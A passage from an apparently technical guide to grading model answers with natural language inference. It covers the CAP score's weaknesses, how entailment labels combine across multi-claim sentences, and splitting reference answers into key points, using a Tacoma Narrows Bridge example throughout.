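Yotkova and colleagues combine the two checks into a single number, and their results show well what such a number can hide. Their CAP score, from September 2026, aims to reproduce a ranking of eight kinds of answer:

1. Exact: identical in meaning to the reference.
2. Equivalent: the same meaning in other words.
3. Alternative-correct: a different answer that is also right.
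4. Overinclusive-valid: the reference plus something true.
5. Partial: only some of the required information.
6. Overinclusive-invalid: the reference plus something false.
7. Invalid: wrong.
8. Contradictory: in direct conflict with the reference or with the question's premise.

The first three share the top rank. The order is a matter of choice, and Yotkova and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want to swap adjacent categories such as partial and overinclusive-valid.

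To calculate CAP, the grader first gives each direction a score D, which is the entailment probability plus 0.30 times the neutral probability. It then takes a weighted average:

CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → answer) + 0.15 × D(answer → reference)

The arrow runs from premise to hypothesis, so the addition check has 85% of the weight.

The test data contain 8,827 examples built from school and university questions. A language model wrote an answer of a specified kind for each, and people relabelled 1,638 of them, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). On the test portion, CAP's rank correlation with the intended order was 60.4 out of a perfect 100, compared with 26.9 for the best of the other measures, a learned machine translation metric called COMET. Given two answers of different rank, CAP scored the better one higher 77.7% of the time, and COMET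 did so 61.1% of the time. None of the other measures used NLI or a prompted judge, so the comparison is little evidence of whether CAP is a good way to combine the two checks.

On one pair of classes CAP does far worse than chance. It gave a correct answer with a true addition a higher score than a partial answer only 16.3% of the time. The formula explains why. Suppose the NLI model is always certain of the right label. The reference entails a partial answer, while the answer leaves the reference open:

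partial: 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.895

For an answer that contains the whole reference and adds a true fact, the labels swap:

overinclusive-valid: 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405

A perfect NLI model would therefore make the reversal worse. The means that Yotkova and colleagues observed are fairly close to these ideal values:

| Kind of answer | Ideal score | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 1.000 | 0.846 |
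| Partial | 0.895 | 0.836 |
| Overinclusive-valid | 0.405 | 0.501 |
| Overinclusive-invalid, if the reference leaves the false part open | 0.405 | 0.392 |
| Alternative-correct, if neutral both ways | 0.300 | 0.367 |
| Contradictory | 0.000 | 0.032 |

CAP scores equivalent and partial answers almost the same. It ranked the equivalent answer higher in only 59.7% of pairs with one of each, which is a serious weakness in a correctness score.

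Changing the weights can't fix all of this. Let α be the weight on the addition check and λ now the credit for neutral. The ideal partial answer outscores the ideal overinclusive-valid one by (2α − 1)(1 − λ), which is 0.49 with CAP's values. The reversal occurs whenever α is above one half. With α below one half, true additions outscore partial answers, but so do false additions that the reference neither supports nor contradicts, because both kinds of addition have the same ideal labels. Partial answers are meant to rank between the two, which no choice of weights can achieve. CAP still scored true additions above false ones in 69.5% of pairs, probably because some false additions clashed with the reference or with what the NLI model had learned in training.

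Weighting the addition check heavily didn't help much either. On the 1,000 tuning examples, rank correlation was 59.4 with α at 0.85 and 58.0 with equal weights.

For the bridge, ideal CAP scores with the original reference would be 0.895 for A and B, and 0 for C and D. With the shortened reference, they would be 1 for A, 0.895 for B, 0.405 for C and 0 for D. A student who gave only the month would lose about a tenth of the marks.

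### How real answers fall into these classes

Yotkova and colleagues also had three language models answer 1,000 of the questions, and people sorted the replies into the eight classes. GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, gave 213 correct answers with true additions and 6 with false additions. For a small Qwen model, the counts were 225 and 16. On these answers, an addition check would have penalised many true additions for every false one it caught. But the models had been told to give short answers without elaboration, and longer answers leave more room for false additions.

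The reversal was milder here than in the constructed data. GPT-4o's partial answers averaged 0.356, below the 0.403 for its overinclusive-valid ones. A likely reason is that the constructed partial answers were strict subsets of the reference, while a real incomplete answer often also includes something the reference lacks, so it fails both checks. However, GPT-4o gave only 37 partial answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's 251 partial answers still scored higher than its overinclusive-valid ones.

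### Correct answers that differ from the only reference

A simpler problem affected even more of GPT-4o's answers. People judged 235 of them correct but different from the reference, and these had a mean CAP score of just 0.316. Neither check can help with such answers, because neither the answer nor the reference entails the other. This happens, for example, when a question asks for a planet and both Jupiter and Mars would be correct.

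*InFact* (2025) distinguishes three ways a question can have more than one correct answer. It may have several answers that name different things, such as the awards Barack Obama has received. The answer may be a description instead of a name, such as one that identifies Canberra by its distance from the coast. Or the answers may differ in detail, like the hospital, city and country where Obama was born. Entailment handles differences in detail well, and it can handle descriptions if the NLI model has learned the relevant facts. It fails on separate answers, and Dzikovska and colleagues removed such questions from their contest corpus because they didn't fit the entailment format.

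References can also be incomplete or out of date. Feng and colleagues had people look up the facts behind a sample of EVOUNA answers without seeing the references. They estimate that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA marks as wrong are factually correct, while only about 4% of those it marks as right are incorrect. Yao and Barbosa's 90.1% measures agreement with marks based on the references, so some of the "errors" in the other 10% may have been good grading.

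A stronger grader doesn't solve this if it has only the same references. In 26 development cases where EVOUNA's mark was "incorrect" but people found the answer factually correct, language models that judged from the references alone gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34. With retrieved facts as well, the averages were 0.65 to 0.78. FactForm therefore accepts a match with the reference, and otherwise uses a note compiled from Wikipedia using only the question, so that a wrong answer can't influence the search. If the note doesn't show whether the answer is correct, an answer less specific than the reference gets 0.85 and one that gives only some of several requested items gets 0.6. On 384 new answers, FactForm marked correct answers down by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.161 to 0.198 for judges with only the references. But on answers that EVOUNA had marked correct, a plain yes-or-no judge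 with the references was more accurate, so a grader with complete and current references may not need the note.

If there are only a few acceptable answers, the examiner should write each one as a separate reference and pass an answer that covers any of them. Joining them with "and" would require an answer to cover all of them. If the list is long or open-ended, as with "Name three cities in Europe", the reference has to be a condition (three different cities, all in Europe), and checking it requires a source of facts as well as an NLI model.

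### Which check for which purpose

The coverage check is the better default for testing whether a system can give the correct answer, used with a reference that contains only what the question asks for. It doesn't mark an answer down for including correct information that the reference lacks, and the GPT-4o counts suggest that false additions are rare in short factual answers.

Where a false addition could do harm, as in medical advice, the examiner also needs to run the addition check, preferably with source passages added to the premise. A contradiction should count against the answer. If the label is neutral, the added material may well be true, so the examiner should send it to a fact-checker or a person instead of deducting marks automatically.

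The addition check makes sense as the main test when the reference is deliberately longer than any good answer, for example when a one-line reply has to be consistent with a full report. Answers must then also meet a minimum level of detail, or one as vague as "it fell" will pass. Requiring both checks is right for deciding whether two answers mean the same thing, but too strict for most marking.

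When both checks matter, reporting two results is better than averaging them. A CAP score of 0.405 could mean that the answer added something true or something false, but an examiner who sees "coverage passed, addition neutral" knows what to look up. Both results still describe the answer as a whole, so an answer with four of five required facts can look the same as an answer with only one. Dividing the reference into key points and running the coverage check on each would distinguish them.

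## Why a single label misleads when a sentence makes several claims

A hypothesis that joins several claims with "and" is true only if every claim is true. A premise therefore entails the hypothesis only if it entails every claim, and contradicts the hypothesis if it contradicts at least one. In all other cases the label is neutral. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, use these rules to check whether a language model's judgements are consistent.

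In effect, the sentence gets the worst label of any of its claims. If contradiction ranks lowest, neutral next and entailment highest, then

label(a₁ and a₂ and … and aₙ) = min(label(a₁), label(a₂), …, label(aₙ))

Using the lowest label for the whole comparison discards every label above it. If a reference answer makes eight claims and a model answer covers seven but doesn't mention the eighth, the lowest label in the coverage check is "neutral", so the whole comparison is "neutral". An answer that covers none of the eight and contradicts none gets the same label. An answer with seven claims right and one wrong gets "contradiction", and so does one with all eight wrong.

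Eight claims with three possible labels each can be labelled in 3⁸ = 6,561 ways. The sentence as a whole is labelled entailment in one of these, neutral in 2⁸ − 1 = 255, and contradiction in the other 6,305. An examiner who sees only "neutral" therefore learns that the answer contradicted none of the claims and missed at least one, but not how many or which.

The entailment probability doesn't show how many of a sentence's claims are entailed either. If a model followed the rules exactly and treated the claims as independent, its probability for the whole sentence would be the product of the probabilities for each claim. Seven claims at 0.98 and one at 0.02 give a product of about 0.017. Eight claims at 0.02 give a product even closer to zero, so both sentences would fail at any sensible pass mark.

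### Answers A and B, claim by claim

The original reference answer on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge makes about five claims. Answer A is "Wind-induced flutter brought it down on 7 November 1940", and answer B is "It fell in November 1940."

| Claim in the reference | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940. | entailment | neutral |
| Aeroelastic flutter caused the collapse. | entailment | neutral |
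| Wind set off the flutter. | entailment | neutral |
| The wind was about 40 miles an hour. | neutral | neutral |
| No person died. | neutral | neutral |
| **All five together** | **neutral** | **neutral** |

Answer A covers three claims and answer B covers none, but the label doesn't show this difference. Contradictions are just as hard to interpret, since answers C and D get the same label for very different mistakes.

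Some systems lose even more information. *CLATTER* (2025) describes a method for detecting hallucinations (statements that a source document doesn't support). It labels a whole claim "not supported" if any part is neutral or contradicted. That is reasonable for detecting hallucinations, because the user wants to know whether anything is wrong. In grading, the same rule would treat leaving out the wind speed like getting the cause wrong.

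### How often this happens

For *PROPSEGMENT* (Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues, 2022), trained raters split sentences from news stories and Wikipedia pages into more than 45,000 propositions and judged each one against another document about the same event or subject. One sentence describes the large art collection at the Andy Warhol Museum and mentions that Pittsburgh was Warhol's hometown. The other document supports the claim about his hometown but not the claims about the museum, so the sentence as a whole is neutral.

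About 90% of the sentences that conveyed any information contained more than one proposition. The other document supported at least part of 46% of sentences, but for 74% of those it supported only part. A grader that checked only whether whole sentences were entailed would therefore have missed about three quarters of the sentences with some support. The corpus is less informative about contradictions, which were only 0.2% of the labels. Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues suspect this is partly because two documents often don't clearly refer to the same situation. A model answer and a reference answer respond to the same question, so contradictions are probably much more common in grading.

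SNLI, a large standard NLI dataset, pairs image captions with short hypotheses written by crowdworkers. *Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) used a model to split the test hypotheses into separate claims, and 89.2% came out as a single claim. The figure depends heavily on the splitter. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) found a single claim in 63.6% of test hypotheses from a version of SNLI with images as premises. Srikanth and Rudinger's prompt produced 3,263 claims from 1,000 SNLI hypotheses, because it lists things like "there is a person" separately. But by any of these counts, few of the hypotheses used to train a classifier on SNLI make as many claims as a typical reference answer.

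### When supported claims hide a false one

The composition rules describe how a careful reader would label a sentence. An NLI model processes the whole sentence at once, and when the sentence makes several claims, the model's label can fail to reflect the one that should decide it.

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives an example from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims to check against evidence. Two of the claims state that APOE4, a gene variant, increases the production of one protein and a chemical change in another in neurons grown from stem cells. They differ in one word, with APOE4 "delaying" the degeneration of certain neurons in one claim and "causing" it in the other. At most one can be right, but the NLI model labelled both as supported. When it judged the three parts of each claim separately, it accepted the shared parts but rejected one of the two statements about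 degeneration.

In CREDENCE, a language model splits each claim, and a program checks that every piece makes one assertion, that no names or numbers have disappeared and that nothing is repeated. A repair step fixes any failures. Tran and colleagues then had a fine-tuned NLI model with 8 billion parameters compare each piece with retrieved evidence. They tested this on five fact-checking datasets, and also tried splitting the claims with a prompt from FActScore, an older tool for checking long texts fact by fact.

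| Collection | Whole claim | Split by CREDENCE | Split with the FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

Tran and colleagues attribute the 26-point gain on SciFact to separating bundled claims, which is hard to reconcile with their own numbers. Only 12% of the SciFact claims use a conjunction to bundle assertions, so correcting every one of them would add at most 12 points. Also, 124 of the 188 claims are false, so a system that rejected everything would score 66%, well above the score for whole claims. Rejecting a claim whenever any piece fails pushes a system toward rejecting everything.

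The paper is also inconsistent about how it combines the pieces. In one place it describes a majority vote, and in another a rule that any refuted piece refutes the whole. By majority vote, both APOE4 claims would still pass, one of them by two to one. The example shows how a false claim can go undetected, but the gains don't show how often this happens. The last column of the table shows that splitting with the wrong prompt lowered scores by 9 points on FEVER and 20 on CovidFact.

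### Sentences that are not lists

The rules also assume that the claims can be judged independently. Suppose a model answers that only one of a bridge's two towers was damaged, and the reference is "The east tower and the west tower were damaged." Each claim in the reference is neutral by itself, because either tower could have been the damaged one. Together they contradict the answer, but the rules would return "neutral".

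A similar example in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) has three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Any two can be true together, but not all three. In general, checking every pair of claims is not enough. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves that for any N of three or more, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims that are consistent in pairs but inconsistent as a whole. The proof is equivalent to putting N people in N − 1 rooms and claiming, for each pair of people, that they are in different rooms. Any two of these claims can be true together, but they can't all be true because at least two people must share a room.

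The rule for entailment can fail too, because an inference only has to be very likely to count as entailment in NLI. Suppose a sentence makes eight claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true given the premise. A reader judging the claims separately might accept all eight. But the chance that all eight are true is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so the reader shouldn't accept the whole sentence.

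Many sentences aren't joined by a simple "and" in the first place:

| Form | Why a list of A and B is not enough |
|---|---|
| A because B | A premise can entail both A and B without entailing that B caused A. |
| If A, then B | The sentence asserts neither A nor B. |
| A or B | A premise can entail the whole without entailing either part. |
| Only A | The sentence also rules out the alternatives to A. |
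| Not both A and B | The sentence is compatible with A alone or B alone. |

"Because" matters most for grading, since so many exam questions ask why something happened. A student who writes "The bridge collapsed. There was also some flutter that day" has stated both halves of "the bridge collapsed because of flutter" but not that one caused the other. CREDENCE prompts its language model to split "A because B" into "A" and "B". In one of the paper's examples, a sentence saying that a website went offline because a database crashed becomes two unconnected statements. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that SAFE, another system that checks texts fact by fact, can also drop links of time and cause between statements. For grading, the link should be a separate claim, such as "Flutter caused the collapse."

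Even splitting a sentence at "and" can lose some of its meaning. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) gives the example of John, who "had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up" with her. Readers infer that the fight came first, and often that it caused the break-up, but a list of the two events conveys neither. Sometimes the parts don't follow from the whole. "Anna and Ben carried the piano upstairs" doesn't entail that Anna carried it upstairs. *ConjNLI* (2020), a test set made by removing, adding or replacing one of the joined parts of a sentence, used two trained experts to label its sentence pairs because these distinctions were too difficult for crowdworkers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it covers that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

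If the connecting word is known, a program can apply the right rule for it. Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, tested this with multiple-choice questions in which every option joins two answers. For a question about what to write with on a whiteboard, for instance, one option could be "a marker and chalk". They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, choose an option directly after writing out its reasoning. In the alternative method, the model judged each answer separately and a program worked out which option was valid. On reading-comprehension questions, the F1 scores out of 100 were as follows:

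| Connecting word | Options judged whole | Parts judged separately |
|---|---|---|
| and | 70.5 | 74.4 |
| or | 65.2 | 82.2 |
| neither … nor | 14.5 | 73.4 |

The model could evidently judge the parts of a "neither … nor" option even when it couldn't combine them. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, also scored below 30 on these options when it judged them whole. However, the program had help that a grader wouldn't have. The connecting word was always explicit, and the program corrected doubtful judgements using the fact that exactly one of the four options was valid.

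For ordinary sentences, someone has to identify the structure first. *TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that uses a language model to list the claims, write a formula connecting them and mark any causal links. If the model doesn't return a valid split, the system checks the claim as a whole. An examiner could sensibly do the same with any reference sentence that is hard to split.

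### Support spread over several sentences

The model answer usually makes several claims too. It is the premise in the coverage check, and comparing the reference with each sentence of the answer and keeping the best result can miss a claim that the sentences entail only together. Suppose a student writes "The wind made the deck twist. The twisting tore the bridge apart." Together the sentences entail that wind caused the collapse, but neither does alone. The best result from a single sentence would be neutral, and the student would lose a point despite giving a correct explanation.

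The shortcut also rewards a student who lists several dates, because it keeps the one that matches and ignores the conflict.

There is a simple rule for combining the labels of claims in a hypothesis, but not for sentences in a premise. Strictly, if one sentence entails the reference, so does the whole answer, but if every sentence is neutral, the whole answer could still have any label. It is safer to split only the hypothesis and keep the premise whole. Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues did this, comparing one proposition at a time with a complete document. They also gave the NLI model the text surrounding the proposition to make clear what its words referred to.

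*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, includes 1,212 pairs of claims that depend on two facts together, such as a lamp being left of a chair and the chair being left of a table. To confirm that both facts are necessary, it removes each in turn and checks whether the conclusion still follows. An examiner can likewise remove sentences from a doubtful answer one at a time to see which ones the entailment label depended on.

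### Does judging claims singly restore the right label?

On short sentences, splitting a hypothesis into single claims, judging each one and applying the rules usually gives a slightly worse label than judging the hypothesis whole. If NLI models judged single claims well, the label should be at least as good.

Srikanth and Rudinger tested six language models on 1,000 SNLI pairs. GPT-4o labelled 88.5% of the pairs correctly when it judged the whole hypothesis, but only 81.9% when the researchers derived the label from its judgements of single claims. All six models were less accurate with the second method, by 2 to 9 points. Newer models would probably do better at both tasks, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with them.

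They read 50 of the cases in which GPT-4o's judgements were inconsistent and found several causes. Some claims had odd wording that is rare in normal NLI data, such as "the thing the person is riding on is a sidewalk". Splitting the hypothesis into claims also lost the connection between "the man" in the hypothesis and the man in the premise. In one case, the model wrongly decided that a claim about a sidewalk didn't follow from the hypothesis, so the claim was dropped from the list. All the remaining claims followed from the premise, so a neutral hypothesis was labelled as entailed.

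Huang found a smaller loss with four ready-made NLI classifiers on the full SNLI test set. The best scored 92.38% on whole hypotheses and 91.65% on single claims. But nearly 90% of these hypotheses make only one claim, so splitting hardly affects them. If all of the loss came from the 1,057 hypotheses with several claims, the score on those fell by about 7 points.

Huang then built a training set, also called Atomic-SNLI, of 625,281 premises paired with single claims. Three small language models trained on it judged single claims better than the same models trained on ordinary SNLI. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.7 points on hypotheses with two claims and by 7 to 10 points on those with three. It fell by 12 to 24 points on those with four, but the test set has only 25 such hypotheses, so each one accounts for 4 points of accuracy.

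These results don't use the strict rules. Instead, Huang added up the three probabilities across all the claims and took the label with the highest total, so that one mistake wouldn't decide the outcome. For one of the models trained on single claims, the paper compares this with the strict rules and with judging the whole sentence:

| Claims in the hypothesis | Whole sentence | Strict rules | Summed probabilities |
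|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (881 hypotheses) | 88.4% | 77.1% | 80.6% |
| 3 (149 hypotheses) | 89.3% | 77.9% | 82.6% |
| 4 (25 hypotheses) | 72.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% |

Elsewhere the paper reports higher accuracies for the same model with summed probabilities, 85.9% for two claims and 86.6% for three, without explaining the difference. These are still lower than the results for whole sentences.

The strict rules did worst on entailment, where every claim has to pass. They recognised only 6 of the 29 entailed hypotheses with three claims, while summing recognised 13. But summing has a serious drawback for grading, because several supported claims can outweigh a false one. With the original bridge reference, answer C entails three claims, leaves one open and contradicts one, so entailment would have the highest total and C would pass despite its twelve invented deaths.

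Vethiappan and colleagues found that context affects how well models judge individual claims. On 17,901 pairs of an image and a hypothesis, judging each claim in isolation corrected 468 labels that were wrong for the whole sentence but made 644 correct labels wrong. When the models saw all the claims together, as parts of one hypothesis, the best accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 75.4% for whole sentences, which is too small a gain to justify much extra work. But whole-sentence accuracy fell from 77.4% for hypotheses with one claim to 63.7% for those with four or more. Vethiappan and colleagues note that part of the fall comes from a larger share of neutral cases, which are the hardest to label.

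Splitting looks better on longer texts. Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues compared the two methods on DocNLI, whose hypotheses vary widely in length. The methods performed about equally well on hypotheses under 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). On longer ones, the model that judged the whole text got worse, while splitting and applying the "and" rule stayed fairly stable. A one-sentence reference may therefore be better left whole if the examiner wants only a single label, but a long paragraph should probably be split.

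Most examiners want more than a single label, and for them these tests understate how useful claim labels are. When claim labels are combined into one label, a single mistake among eight claims can change the result. If the mark depends on how many key points an answer covers, the same mistake changes the mark by only one point. Labelling each claim also shows where a text goes wrong. In a test on 2,500 machine-written summaries, Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues used claim labels to work out which words the source supported. They recovered 50% of the supported words on average, compared with 17% for a model that accepted or rejected each summary whole.

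The whole-sentence label is still useful as a check on the labels for single claims. In 87.9% of Srikanth and Rudinger's examples, GPT-4o's label for the whole hypothesis was consistent with its labels for the single claims. Their figures imply that the whole-sentence label was wrong in about 24% of the inconsistent cases, compared with 10% of the consistent ones. An examiner who can reread only a few dozen answers should start with those where the labels conflict.

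## Splitting the reference answer into key points

A key point is a claim from the reference answer that a good answer should contain. An examiner can run the coverage check separately for each key point instead of comparing a model answer with the whole reference. Each hypothesis is then a short sentence that makes one claim, and its label shows whether the answer made that point.

### Facets, content units and nuggets

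Researchers were splitting reference answers into smaller parts long before NLI models were good enough to grade answers against them. A science tutor who learns only that a child's answer was wrong doesn't have much information for choosing the next question. To give a tutoring program more detail, Nielsen and Ward (2007), in *A Corpus of Fine-Grained Entailment Relations*, split reference answers into facets. Most facets consist of two related words and the relation between them. They planned about 69,000 facet labels for almost 16,000 answers from schoolchildren, or roughly four per answer.

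"A long string produces a low pitch" has four facets: there is a long string, the string produces something, a pitch is produced, and the pitch is low. Facets are too small to use as marks, because a child who writes "A long string produces a high pitch" would get three out of four for an answer that is the opposite of correct. Nielsen and Ward wanted the facet labels to help a tutor choose what to ask next, which doesn't require adding them up.

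Two of their choices are still useful for grading. They split "The string is tighter, so the pitch is higher" into one facet for each half and a third for the causal link. They also initially labeled anything the question already provided as "Assumed". The question asked why the pitch gets higher, so the child only had to supply the tighter string.

Key points resemble the "content units" used to evaluate summaries in the pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004. To find these units, annotators compare several human summaries of the same material and pick out pieces of meaning that the writers may have worded differently. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it, so its importance depends on several writers instead of one.

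Researchers who study search engines and question answering call a key point a "nugget". Assessors at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of contests, began using nuggets in 2003 to grade answers to questions such as who a certain person was. They listed the facts a good answer could contain and marked each one "vital" or "okay". Systems lost credit for missing a vital nugget but not an okay one.

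### From a reference to a list of points

The procedure for a reference answer has five steps:

1. List the claims in the reference, including links such as "because" and conditions such as "if".
2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it on its own.
3. Remove anything that the question already states or didn't ask for.
4. Merge claims that repeat each other.
5. Mark each remaining point as required or optional.

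A language model can do most of the first two steps. The others depend on what the question is meant to test, so the examiner should do them or at least approve the result.

Claimify, a tool from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), is a good model for the first two steps. It prompts a language model to select the checkable content of a sentence, resolve any ambiguity and then split the sentence into claims. It leaves out a sentence if the context doesn't settle its meaning, as with "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean both advances at both companies or one at each. Leaving out a sentence of a reference answer would lose a key point, so the examiner should rewrite the ambiguous sentence instead.

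Claimify also puts words it has inferred from the context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". An examiner reviewing the key points can then see what the splitter added. It's probably best to remove the brackets before running the NLI model, because its training data will have contained few sentences like this.

The bridge reference makes about five claims. One of them, that wind set off the flutter, adds almost nothing to the claim that aeroelastic flutter caused the collapse, because aeroelastic flutter is by definition driven by moving air. Merging the two leaves four points:

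| | Key point |
|---|---|
| K1 | The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940. |
| K2 | The wind was blowing at about 40 miles an hour when the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed. |
| K3 | Aeroelastic flutter caused the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge to collapse. |
| K4 | No person died in the collapse of the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge. |

There is no separate point for "the bridge collapsed", since the question already says so.

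Each point should also state only the minimum that deserves the mark, because an answer must be at least as specific as the point to pass the coverage check. K3 currently requires the student to identify aeroelastic flutter. An examiner who would also accept "the wind made it twist more and more until it broke" should write "A self-reinforcing vibration driven by the wind caused the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge to collapse". Answers that use the technical term also entail this version, and they will pass if the NLI model interprets the term correctly.

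### Should the wind speed and the deaths count?

The question asks when and why the bridge collapsed. K1 and K3 answer it, so both are required.

K2, the wind speed, is harder to classify as required or optional. It contributes a little to the explanation, because it shows that the bridge fell in a fairly moderate wind. But a student can explain flutter without knowing the speed, so K2 should be optional, like an "okay" nugget. It would be required if the question asked what was surprising about the collapse.

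K4 has nothing to do with when or why, so the third step of the procedure, applied strictly, would remove it. Without it, though, answer C's twelve invented deaths would go unnoticed, as they did with the shortened reference. K4 should earn no credit, but it can stay on the list just for catching contradictions.

If it isn't clear whether a point is required, the examiner can borrow from the pyramid method and ask several experts to answer the question without seeing the reference. If five experts answer and all of them mention flutter but only one gives the wind speed, the speed is probably optional.

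### Checking the list against the reference

Two entailment checks show whether the list of key points matches the reference answer. In the first, the reference is the premise and each point in turn is the hypothesis, and every point should be entailed. In the second, all the points joined together are the premise and the reference is the hypothesis. For this second check, the list has to include anything the examiner removed on purpose, or the check will fail.

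Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, turns the two checks into scores for the split of any text:

correctness = (number of points the text entails) / (number of points)

completeness = P(entailment), with the joined points as premise and the text as hypothesis

A list can do well on one and badly on the other. Metropolitansky and Larson compared four ways of extracting claims from answers by Microsoft Copilot, using the same language model for all of them. They measured how many of the claims followed from the source, and how many of the checkable pieces of information in each sentence the claims covered:

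| Method | Claims that follow from the source | Checkable information covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore's claims were nearly all faithful, but they left out almost half of the information. An examiner who checked only for faithfulness would have rated VeriScore the best of the four.

The first check can also catch a splitter that corrects the text. Huang describes a false claim about Lanny Flaherty that a splitter could replace with his true date of birth. In fact-checking, this would hide an error, and in grading, the examiner would be marking answers against a reference that nobody had approved, even if the correction was right.

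Neither check detects repetition. For this, Huang puts two points in the same group if either entails the other, and calculates the entropy of the groups,

entropy = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of the points in each group. K1 to K4 form four groups of one, which gives an entropy of 1.39 using natural logarithms. Adding "The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in November 1940", which K1 entails, makes five points in four groups, and the entropy falls to 1.33. Five separate points would have given 1.61.

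However, entropy also rises with the number of pieces, even when the pieces are bad. The highest entropy in Huang's comparison, 2.62, came from a small Llama model whose correctness score was only 10.8%. For a short list of points, it's simpler to check each pair for entailment in both directions, which takes 12 comparisons for four points.

NLI models have had mixed results on these checks. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) used a small NLI classifier to judge whether a proposition belonged to a sentence, and it was right on 92.8% of 4,567 pairs. Its main fault was accepting too many propositions, including 16% of those that came from other sentences in the same article. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims themselves and found that an NLI model's verdicts differed from their labels on 32 claims in one set-up and 12 in another, while a prompted GPT-4o's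 differed on 5.

A likely reason for the gap is that the true propositions in the first test were made of words from the sentence itself, whereas many of the Copilot claims included words from the surrounding context. Key points usually include such words too. A reference rarely has more than about ten points, so the examiner can do both checks by reading and use the NLI model as a second opinion.

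### Bad splits and how to notice them

| Fault | Example | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost cause | "The bridge collapsed" and "There was flutter" | The joined points don't entail the reference |
| Lost condition | "The patient can take ibuprofen if she has no kidney disease" becomes "The patient can take ibuprofen" | The reference doesn't entail the point |
| False exclusivity | "Flutter was the only cause of the collapse" | The reference doesn't entail the point |
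| Unresolved pronoun | "It was about 40 miles an hour" | The point is unclear when read alone |
| Overlap | "It collapsed in November 1940" and "It collapsed on 7 November 1940" | One point entails the other |
| Too fine | "There was a wind" | Almost every answer passes |

Some of these faults are easy to miss. NLI models tend to count a claim as entailed if a reader would infer it, and a reader told that there was flutter and that the bridge collapsed may well assume that the flutter caused the collapse. The second check could then pass even though the list omits the causal link, so it's worth looking for every "because" in the reference by eye.

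A single word can make a key point falsely exclusive. "The cause of the collapse was flutter" suggests that flutter was the only cause, so an answer that also blames the bridge's narrow, flexible deck might be labelled a contradiction. K3 avoids this by stating only that flutter caused the collapse. The first check often misses unresolved pronouns because the premise makes it obvious what "it" refers to. The examiner should therefore read the list once without the reference.

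*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of overlap. The source text says that the tennis player Gabriela Sabatini set up a foundation that supports children's education and sports programmes in Argentina. The prompt from FActScore, an older fact-checking tool, produced one claim about education, one about sports programmes, and one about both in Argentina. If these were key points, a student who knew what the foundation does would get three points, while one who knew only about education would get one.

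Overlap seems to be normal for this prompt. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, three raters judged the claims that four methods had extracted from 25 model responses. They found FActScore's lists about as complete as the best, but almost all contained overlapping claims. The lists also contained trivial claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

The first batch of graded answers can reveal faults that the checks missed. If every answer passes a point, the point may be trivial or the question may already contain it. If even very good answers fail it, the wording is probably too demanding. Two points that always get the same label may overlap, or students who know one fact may tend to know the other, so the examiner should reread both points before merging them.

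### How fine to split

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits into one claim for each state. These can be split further into claims like "California has implemented a ban" and eventually "California exists". For this reason, and because smaller claims hadn't consistently improved fact-checking, they left atomicity (how close each claim is to a single fact) out of their criteria.

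Automatic splitters vary widely in how finely they divide text. Lu and colleagues had one language model split two sentences about Sabatini's life after tennis using four different methods, which produced 2, 7, 8 and 11 claims.

People don't agree on the number of propositions either. Li and colleagues used the Wikipedia part of PROPSEGMENT, where three annotators had split each sentence into propositions. On the test sentences, two annotators' counts for the same sentence differed by 2.03 on average, a large difference given the corpus average of 4.18 propositions per sentence. The rank correlation between annotators was 0.735. Sentence length alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the counts in the reference annotation, so much of the agreement between annotators may reflect that longer sentences contain more propositions.

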